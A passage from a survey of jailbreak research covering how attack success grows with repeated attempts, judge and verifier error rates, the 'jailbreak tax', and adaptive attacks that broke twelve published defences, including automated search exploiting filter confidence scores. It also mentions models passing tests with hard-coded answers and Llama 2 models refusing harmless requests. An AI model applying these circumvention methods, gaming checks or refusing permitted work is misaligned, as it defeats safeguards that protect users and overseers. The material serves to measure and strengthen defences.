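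Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models on standard sets of harmful requests and used another language model to judge the responses. Without an attack, the results roughly followed a power law. When they added text designed to weaken refusals, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell much faster on weaker models. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

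Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. In Biroli's model, $E=-\log p$ follows a bell curve across requests, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The surviving share is then approximately the average of

$$\exp\!\left(-N e^{-E}\right)$$

over that bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law needs, so the exponent isn't constant. It keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $\log N$ when $N$ is very large.

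Biroli tested this with 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 400 requests, on two Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters. On the larger model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at around 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. Power laws fitted to the first 100 attempts gave exponents between 0.13 and 0.28.

The models also differed in how well they predicted the surviving share between 100 and 10,000 attempts from data on the first 100. Depending on the language model and the judge, Biroli's forecasts were typically off by a factor of at most 1.2, the Beta model's by 1.25 to 1.9, and the simple power law's by 1.4 to 20.

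These results are consistent with SABER's small error. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten and measured the error in percentage points of ASR, while Biroli extrapolated by a factor of 100 and measured it as a ratio. If 2% of requests survive and the forecast was 4%, the forecast is off by two percentage points of ASR but by a factor of two in the surviving share. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

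Biroli attributes the crossover to the finite size of the test set. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once nearly everything else has succeeded, that request makes up most of the surviving share, which then falls exponentially. In the made-up test set above, the surviving share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts up to 10,000. It then drops from 8% to 2.3% at 100,000 attempts and to about 0.0003% at a million, because only the last group is left.

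If this explanation is right, a larger test set should delay the crossover. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the crossover came later in larger subsets. On the larger Qwen model, the exponent was already rising well before any single request accounted for most of the surviving share, so the hardest request can't explain that rise.

A judge's mistakes can also produce an exponential. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, every request seems to have a $p$ of at least 1%, even those the model always refuses. With the more lenient judge, the crossover on the smaller Qwen model came after about 100 attempts. Biroli checked a sample of 97 replies that only this judge had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found that two were harmful. With the stricter judge, there was no crossover within 10,000 attempts.

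Both sides agree that an exponential takes over when the smallest $p$ is clearly above zero. The question is whether that minimum is a property of the attacked model or only of the particular requests tested. The experiments described by Halder and colleagues don't settle this, because a stronger attack raises $p$ for every request and would also exhaust a fixed test set sooner. But Biroli used random noise on small open models, not the stronger attacks that produced the crossover. Repeating those attacks on test sets of increasing size would test the question directly.

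For random variation, the evidence seems better for a rising exponent than for a fixed one. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the most vulnerable models, and why Feng and colleagues found that SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates. A developer who relies on a power law should expect attackers with large budgets to do somewhat better than the forecast.

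### Must every refusal eventually fail?

If every request has a $p$ above zero, ASR@N approaches 100% as $N$ grows, whichever of these curves is right. A Beta distribution has this built in, because it gives no weight to a $p$ of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a share $z$ of requests can never succeed:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-z)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}N^{-a}\right)$$

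This levels off at $1-z$. If 10% of requests in the earlier example could never succeed, ASR would be 66% at 100 attempts, 80% at 1,000 and 86% at 10,000, and it would never exceed 90%.

There are reasons to expect both kinds of request. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so no text is strictly impossible if a program samples from the full distribution. But many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make a particular answer impossible. A deterministic filter can also make an answer impossible if the prompt never changes.

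An extremely small $p$ is, in practice, equivalent to a $p$ of zero. If $p$ is one in a trillion, a million attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. An attacker's chance of success is small only if $p$ is small compared with $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts they can make.

Testing can't show that $p$ is zero, but it can set an upper limit. Suppose that $n$ independent attempts at a request all fail. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

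$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 95% confidence, 100 failures show only that $p$ is below about 3%, and 10,000 failures show that it is below about 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.6% for a test with no successes, which matches the slightly stricter two-sided version of this calculation for 100 trials. They also warn that a common way of computing error bars by resampling the data gives an interval from 0% to 0% here, which makes it look certain that $p$ is zero.

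This limit is weak when the attacker has as many attempts as the tester. If $p$ were $3/n$, an attacker making $n$ attempts would succeed 95% of the time. To show that an attacker with $N$ attempts has at most about a 1% chance of succeeding, the tester would need roughly $300N$ failures in a row on that request, or 300,000 if the attacker has 1,000 attempts.

Adding up failures from different requests doesn't avoid the problem. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen requests and all 10,000 fail, the tester can't conclude that the average $p$ is below 0.03%. If 2% of all such requests succeeded every time, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 13% of the time. As evidence about untested requests, the result is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000.

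The number of requests that seem unbreakable also depends on the judge. For the larger Qwen model, Biroli counted four of the 400 requests with no success in 10,000 attempts according to the lenient judge, and 25 according to the stricter one. When both judges had to agree on a success, there were 43. Each of these requests could have a $p$ of zero or of one in 50,000. Biroli's model assumes only that their difficulty exceeds some level, so its forecasts don't require knowing whether $p$ is zero or just very small.

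### Rare behaviour across a whole deployment

A popular model also faces the problem of scale without anyone retrying. Many people send different requests, and the developer wants to know whether any of them will get a harmful reply. If $n$ queries have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ and each is sent once, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A small test can miss the queries most likely to get harmful replies. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 50% chance of getting a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a service that handles a million queries will receive about 100 of them.

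In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk from a small test. They estimate $p$ for each test query, even if the model's reply was safe, by either sampling many replies or reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They convert each $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten scores on this basis and extend it to estimate the highest $p$ among many more queries.

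They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. The language models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these predictions, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest $p$ among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within that range.

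A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But for a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten.

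Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up. Fixing the worst few queries would not remove that risk.

These forecasts and the curves for ASR@N depend on opposite ends of the distribution of $p$. After many retries of every request, ASR@N depends mainly on how many requests have a very low $p$, whereas much of the risk across a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest $p$. A curve that fits one end well can fit the other badly, so a developer who has measured ASR@N still needs a separate estimate for the deployment as a whole.

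Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest $p$ would exceed 50%. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real services handle billions of queries a day.

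The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. A developer can approximate this by drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release. The assumption fails if users come up with new kinds of requests, or if attackers change their queries after seeing how the model replies.

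## How the verifier decides what counts as success

In a study, a *judge* (a model, a classifier or a person) decides whether each reply was a success. In a pipeline, the verifier decides. Either can check that the reply isn't a refusal, that it is harmful, or that it achieves the request's goal. These checks can produce very different success rates, though people often treat them as the same.

### Three checks that can disagree

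The simplest check looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give an example where it fails. Someone asked a model for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model replied with a warning that detergent can be deadly. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the check counted it as a success.

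A check for harmful content can pass failed jailbreaks and miss successful ones. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can use toxic language without answering the request, while a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. One dataset in the study contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. Human labelers judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful jailbreaks.

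What counts as success depends on the kind of harm. A harassing message is harmful as soon as someone sends it, but instructions have to be correct and usable to do harm. Human reviewers don't always check that they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, people labelled a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its malicious code would not have run. A success rate based on such labels measures how often the model tries to comply more than how useful its replies are.

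### The same replies under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues, who sampled Llama 2-7B 100 times per request, also tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each reply a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, applied the rubric from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which scores refusals as zero and other replies by how specific and convincing they are.

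One attack translated requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The table compares its results on all three models with those for plain repetition.

| Scoring method | Low-resource languages, three models | 100 unchanged repetitions, Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with rubric | 2.7% | 50% |
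| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

Of the eight attacks, the translation attack ranked first by keyword matching and last by the rubric. The researchers read its 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A pipeline that checked for refusal phrases would have accepted those replies and stopped retrying without a useful answer.

The rubric wasn't always stricter than the classifier. For an attack that presented requests as fiction, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric. Without independent labels, it isn't clear which rate was more accurate.

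The study also covers only small open models, and the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance. They didn't independently check Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge, and some attacks used Qwen3-30B to write or select prompts, which could have favoured those attacks in the final scoring. The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgement. The difference between 50% and 42% therefore means little, but these limits couldn't plausibly explain a fall from 96.0% to 2.7%.

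Davis and colleagues found a similar problem when they kept the judge's instructions fixed and changed only the judge model. The reported attack success rate of one attack on Qwen2-7B ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge also took part in its own run of the attack, so some of the difference may come from the attack. The judges were small models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might agree more.

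In their proposed remedy, a model is first given only the reply, without the original request, and infers what request the reply would answer. It then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original, using similar decoy requests for comparison. This narrowed the range for the same attack to between 36% and 48%, and the method almost never counted a refusal as a success. But it missed many real successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from the human labels by an average of 0.43 for substantive answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones.

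### How retries multiply a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of unsuccessful replies, its *false-positive rate*. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts follows the same formula as for real successes:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With $f=1\%$ and $N=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A study could therefore report an ASR@100 of 63% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

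To keep false successes below 5% of requests, the false-positive rate $f$ has to be below about 0.05% for 100 attempts and 0.0005% for 10,000. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, and the best had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, far above these limits. At 3.9%, a false success becomes more likely than not after 18 attempts. However, these sets contain many borderline replies. Most replies from a well-trained model are plain refusals, which a good judge should rarely count as successes, so its false-positive rate over a whole run could be much lower.

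The mistakes are also not fully independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight model-based judges. If false positives cluster on a few requests, they inflate ASR less than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, a judge might count every failed reply to 1% of the requests as a success, and no failed replies to the rest. Its average $f$ would still be 1%, but it would add only one percentage point to ASR at any number of attempts.

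Clustering also makes a second judge less useful, because it will often make the same mistake as the first. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. With real judges, voting had this effect on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined how much a judge's mistakes affect the reported success rates of attacks that sample many replies. People labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really were harmful.

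Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. They might do better on ordinary replies, because the first judge had already filtered out the easy refusals. Correcting for precision can also make the success rate too low, because the correction treats each success as if it rested on a single flagged reply. If half of all flagged replies are real and a request has five flagged replies, the chance that at least one is real is 97%, assuming independence. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

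Checking every flagged reply by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, removes most false positives but can't recover the successes that an automated grader missed, and there can be many of these. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 successes. The grader counted 402, and the person agreed with 342 of them, so the grader missed 31% of the successes the person found. The sample deliberately included many replies that the grader had found difficult, so this isn't its usual error rate.

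Retrying tends to reduce the effect of missed successes on ASR, because the judge needs to detect only one success per request. If a request produces three successes and the judge independently misses each with 31% probability, it will miss all three about 3% of the time. False positives accumulate with retries, because a request wrongly counted as a success stays counted even if the model refuses every later attempt. An automated judge is therefore more likely to overstate ASR with a large attempt budget than a single-attempt test would suggest.

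### Which goals have a cheap test

A poor verifier is a problem for an attacker too, because the pipeline may stop with a wrong answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt achieves the goal, $r$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The verifier accepts a given attempt with probability $s=rp+f(1-p)$. Iyengar's formula for the chance that the pipeline ends with a correct answer is

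$$\frac{rp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 100% as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the verifier's precision. More attempts don't change it, so the whole expression approaches that precision. The table shows this limit for a verifier that accepts every correct answer.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds ($p$) | $f=5\%$ | $f=1\%$ | $f=0.01\%$ |
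|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 50% |

Stronger refusal training lowers $p$, so an attacker needs more attempts to get a success. If the verifier is poor, the lower $p$ also reduces the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share hardly changes if the verifier is almost perfect.

Some computer-security tasks have almost perfect verifiers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for memory errors in widely used software. A standard tool detects invalid memory access while a program runs, so it can separate real bugs from false reports by the model. All 112 bugs that the team had earlier reported to Firefox's makers turned out to be real. Deciding which bugs matter takes more judgement. Human reviewers agreed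 exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

Ordinary software tests are less reliable because they check only some of the ways a program can fail. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Weaker models' programs failed the more thorough tests more often. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. If a wrong program does enough damage, the best limit on attempts is often below ten. Tests can also reject correct programs, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes, but a pipeline can usually make up for this with more attempts.

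A model can also pass a test by cheating. To evaluate Claude's ability to exploit software flaws, Anthropic used a benchmark that repeats its harder checks under randomised conditions, so a hard-coded answer fails. Running code is therefore a strong signal of success only if the check closely matches the goal.

There may be no quick way to test a written answer about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading language models without safety classifiers, while the others could use only the internet.

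Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and the participants who used them requested the correct materials about as often as the others. A program could have produced a hundred more answers in minutes, but testing them in the laboratory would have taken far longer.

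So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. An expert can reject some bad answers by reading them, which a novice can't do. How much retrying helps therefore depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the field, and it could help more in biology if models become able to judge laboratory advice reliably.

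### Whether the answers are still useful

Even when a jailbreak gets a real answer, that answer may be worse than the one the model would have given to a harmless request. Researchers call this loss the *jailbreak tax*. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it by taking ordinary tasks with easily graded answers and making them look harmful. The best attacks reduced accuracy little or not at all. The largest losses, above 90%, came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request.

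Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the test on newer models. In this study from May, the researchers at Anthropic applied 28 attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. They tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and measured the relative loss

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without an attack}}$$

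Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 under attack outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without an attack.

Most of Opus 4.6's accuracy loss came from one DNA cloning benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the average loss was about 3.5%. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on a benchmark that needs a lot of reasoning (21.8%) than on one that mainly tests recall (12.0%). Attacks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. Plain repetition adds no text, so it probably reduces accuracy very little, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test it.

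The study may overstate what an attacker could obtain. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and used an answer key to pick the most accurate one. An attacker without the key would have to guess which was best. The researchers chose the baseline result without an attack the same way, so the relative loss is probably more reliable than the accuracy scores. They also measured accuracy separately from whether an attack gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 attacks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. But the strongest automated attack did evade them in most tests, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under that attack.

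A preliminary experiment in the same paper suggests otherwise. Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required many steps and tool use. Nine attacks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions. The drop may be larger because small errors build up over a long task, but the researchers had also adapted the attacks imperfectly, and in at least one case the attack text disrupted the task instructions.

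Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on such losses when they argue that a model is safe. The agent experiment supports the same caution. Its average loss was high, but losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and an attacker who can compare the results needs only the attack with the smallest loss.

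## What failure signals add to each new attempt

A guided retry uses what earlier failures revealed to shape the next attempt. How much this helps depends on what a failure reveals and whether the controller can use it.

### From one bit to an error message

The least informative signal is whether the system blocked the request or let it through. It can carry at most one bit of information per attempt, and usually carries much less. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

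$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit when the chance of success, $p$, is 50%, but at most 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%, because the controller could have predicted the failure anyway. A hundred results at $p$ = 1% carry about 8 bits at most.

The text of a refusal can also reveal details such as which part of the request the model objected to. This helps an honest user rephrase a harmless question, but it gives an attacker the same information. If the model refuses in the same words every time, the text adds no new information after the first attempt.

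A numerical score lets the controller compare two failures and build on the one that came closer to succeeding. The score may come from the target system, such as a classifier's confidence, or from a judge the attacker runs. A developer can withhold the classifier's confidence but cannot control the attacker's judge.

An error from running code is often the most specific failure signal because it may name the faulty line. A refusal contains no code to run, so such an error can appear only after the model has complied. It therefore helps repair a flawed answer but doesn't help overcome a refusal.

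The controller can record the failure signals while starting a new conversation for every attempt. The model then cannot see its earlier refusals, although a monitor run by the provider might detect the repeated probing.

### Why the formulas for independent attempts no longer apply

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ assumes that a failure leaves the next attempt's chance unchanged. When attempts depend on one another, let $q_k$ be the chance that attempt $k$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is then

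$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-q_k)$$

For independent attempts at one request, every $q_k$ equals $p$. Guidance can make $q_k$ rise. If it starts at 1% and doubles after each failure, the chance of success within six attempts is 51%, compared with 6% for independent attempts that each have a 1% chance. But a controller can get stuck. If its chance is 10% on the first attempt, 5% on the second and zero from then on, its total chance of success never exceeds 14.5%, however many attempts it makes.

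The Beta model that Feng and colleagues use has no term for an attacker who learns.

The upper limit of $3/n$ after $n$ failures also assumes that attempts are independent. If a program retries blindly and fails a hundred times, its failures don't limit the success rate of a program that adapts. A hundred failures within a single guided run don't count as a hundred trials either, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones.

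One solution is to treat the whole run as a single trial, restart it from scratch many times, and count the runs that succeed. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, did this for a harmless task in which an agent picks a software tool for a user's request. They made 1,000 runs of ten rounds each, and in each round they added misleading tools based on the agent's previous pick. The resulting limit applies only to that way of generating tools, just as a limit from a jailbreak test applies only to the attacker tested.

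Their results also show that the independence assumption can be far off. With 95% confidence, the agent's chance of choosing a suitable tool was at most 50% in a single round and at most 20% in all ten rounds. If the rounds were independent, a 50% chance in each would give a 0.1% chance of choosing a suitable tool in all ten. The rounds of a run share the same user request, and the agent probably handles some requests well every time.

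### A harmless example

Yeon and colleagues also let the agent, a model with eight billion parameters, try again after choosing a wrong tool. In one test, the misleading tools had labels such as "official". In another, the list contained many near-copies of good tools. Some retries included simulated feedback, such as a permission error or an irrelevant output. The table gives upper limits on the probability that the agent ended up with a suitable tool.

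| Retries allowed | Misleading labels | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One, plain | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One, with the failed tool removed | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Two, with feedback from earlier tries | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The rise from 0.57 to 0.70 can't all be due to feedback, because the number of retries also went from one to two. In the test with misleading labels, a plain retry succeeded on about 14% of the failures. A second plain retry with the same success rate would raise 0.57 to 0.63, leaving about 0.07 that the feedback could explain. This estimate is rough because it treats upper limits as measured rates.

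In a cleaner comparison, between the two versions with a single retry, removing the tool that had just failed raised the share of failures rescued from about 14% to 26%. An independent second try with a 50% chance of success would have rescued half of the failures. The agent evidently tended to repeat its mistakes, so knowing only that a choice had failed helped once the controller acted on it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

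In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested guided attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The defences included protective instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each one, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their methods ranged from automated search to a public competition with more than 500 participants, and they verified the successful attacks by hand. One defence let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Circuit breakers, which had limited random variation to a 52% success rate in the Best-of-N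 experiment, failed on every HarmBench request, although the two tests differed in more than the attack.

Nasr and colleagues argue that fixed test sets overstate robustness. Developers often build a defence using examples of known attacks, and the public collections are small, so a defence can fit them closely without protecting against anything else. Real attackers also design their attacks after seeing the finished defence. A low attack success rate on a fixed set therefore shows mainly that the old attacks no longer work. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that merely reported near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

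A successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was too weak to break it.

The jump from near zero to 90% doesn't measure the effect of failure signals alone, because the new attacks also had more computing power and better designs, and some exploited knowledge of the defence. Against one defence with a hidden check, automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked and 95% with full details, so most of its success didn't depend on those details.

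Automated search also got past the study's four filters, at rates from 71% to over 90%. It used each filter's confidence score as well as its decision to block or allow. The decision alone gives the search less information, but in principle a program with enough attempts can use that too. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### What the extra effort costs

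Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and say they did not study how hard each defence is to break. This is normal in computer security, where a test's result should depend on the defence and not on how long the tester is willing to keep trying. They add that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware shouldn't count as secure in the way that good cryptography does.

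Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that this leaves out whether the result is worth the effort, since a real attacker will exploit a weakness only if it is. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its *work factor*. A defence that makes an attack take a hundred times as much effort is useful, even if an attacker with unlimited resources always succeeds.

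They measure effort in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $P$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes roughly

$$C\approx 2PL$$

operations. Adding this up over the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks puts different methods on one scale.

Their experiments compared, among other attacks, a blind method with a guided one on small open models. The blind method picked a known disguise for the request at random each time. In the guided method, another model rewrote the request after reading the target's last reply and the judge's verdict. Each method had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. Effort in the table is the average number of operations per request, in trillions, by the time half the requests had succeeded.

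| Target model | ASR@10, blind | ASR@10, guided | Effort, blind | Effort, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B with added safety training | 83% | 75% | 25 | 45 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 52 | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference optimisation | 67% | 75% | 41 | 80 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90% | 79% | 26 | 72 |

The guided method did better than the blind one on some models and worse on others. Wherever it reached 50%, it needed 1.2 to 2.8 times as much computation as the blind method.

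This isn't a fair test of feedback, because the disguises came from other people's trial and error. The "blind" attacker began with lessons that the guided one had to work out in ten attempts, using a model with only seven billion parameters. On stronger targets, attackers that adapted did clearly better in AI4I's tests. Counting operations also leaves out the fees and account suspensions that a provider can impose.

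More computation brings diminishing returns. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack across several model families and fitted the results with a saturating exponential. In its simplest form, such a curve is

$$S(C)=S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/c}\right)$$

where $S$ is the success score, $C$ the computation spent and $S_{\max}$ a ceiling. Every additional amount $c$ closes 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so most of the gain comes early. Attacks that worked through ordinary prompting tended to use computation more efficiently than those based on numerical optimisation. Success also depended strongly on the goal, and misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content.

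The ceiling on an attack's success depends on the attack as well as the model, so an attacker who gets stuck can switch methods. In one experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attack tuned on a small model and then replayed against a larger model levelled off at 15%. The attack did not adapt to the larger model's replies, so extra effort on the small model soon stopped helping.

### Attackers weaker than their targets

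A failure signal helps only an attacker that can interpret it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four attacks in which one model writes prompts for another. They first removed the attacking models' refusals so that all of them would take part. For each pair, they counted how many of 50 HarmBench requests succeeded at least once in up to 25 attempts, and kept the result of the best attack.

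Success depended mostly on the gap in general ability, measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Let $A$ be the attacker's score and $T$ the target's, both as fractions, and let $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The median curve across the targets was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(A)-\operatorname{logit}(T)\bigr]-0.79$$

If both models score the same, this gives an attack success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 80% against a target that scores 60% would succeed on 71% of requests. With the scores reversed, it would succeed on 8%.

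A deployed model's protection weakens over time even if nobody changes the model, because more capable attackers keep appearing. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

Four early Llama models didn't fit the pattern because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. The Llama 2 models are also known for refusing harmless requests. The exam is also only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. A weak model specially trained to attack might do much better than expected from its score, though existing attackers of this kind often transfer poorly to new targets.

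They also forecast from the same curve that human testers will become less effective as models surpass human ability. People still outperformed automated search in the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues selected for a direct comparison, breaking every defence while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But the human result pools the efforts of many competitors, so it doesn't show what one person could do.

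Panfilov and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of signal quality. They kept the attacking model fixed and varied the judge that gave it feedback. Better judges agreed more closely with an independent assessment, but using them hardly changed how often the attack succeeded within 25 attempts. The judge's quality mattered only for choosing the best prompt afterwards.

More accurate verdicts thus added little for these attackers, both small models that could also read the target's replies. A stronger attacker might gain more from the same feedback, as the stronger model did when Zhou and colleagues used feedback to make agents safer.

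### Retries that stall

Even an explicit reason for a rejection may not help. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers and ran on open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. In two of the three designs, a verifier checked each proposed action against rules such as confirming the customer's identity. If the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could revise.

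Most rejections did not lead to a deadlock. Of 2,414 unbroken runs of rejections, more than 95% contained only one rejection. In 28 episodes, however, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row and gave the same reason each time, and only one of those episodes succeeded. Sah and colleagues conclude that allowing five or ten tries would make almost no difference, because the agent was repeating itself.

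That seems right for these agents, but their setup made stalling more likely. They ran at temperature 0, so chance variation could not get them out of a loop. The verifiers also sometimes rejected legitimate steps, which revision could not fix. The results do not concern refusals of harmful requests. They show only that $q_k$ can stay near zero even when the controller receives a clear signal.

Rejections may have lowered the agents' success rate only slightly. Episodes with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither, so the agents did poorly at the tasks even without rejections or errors.

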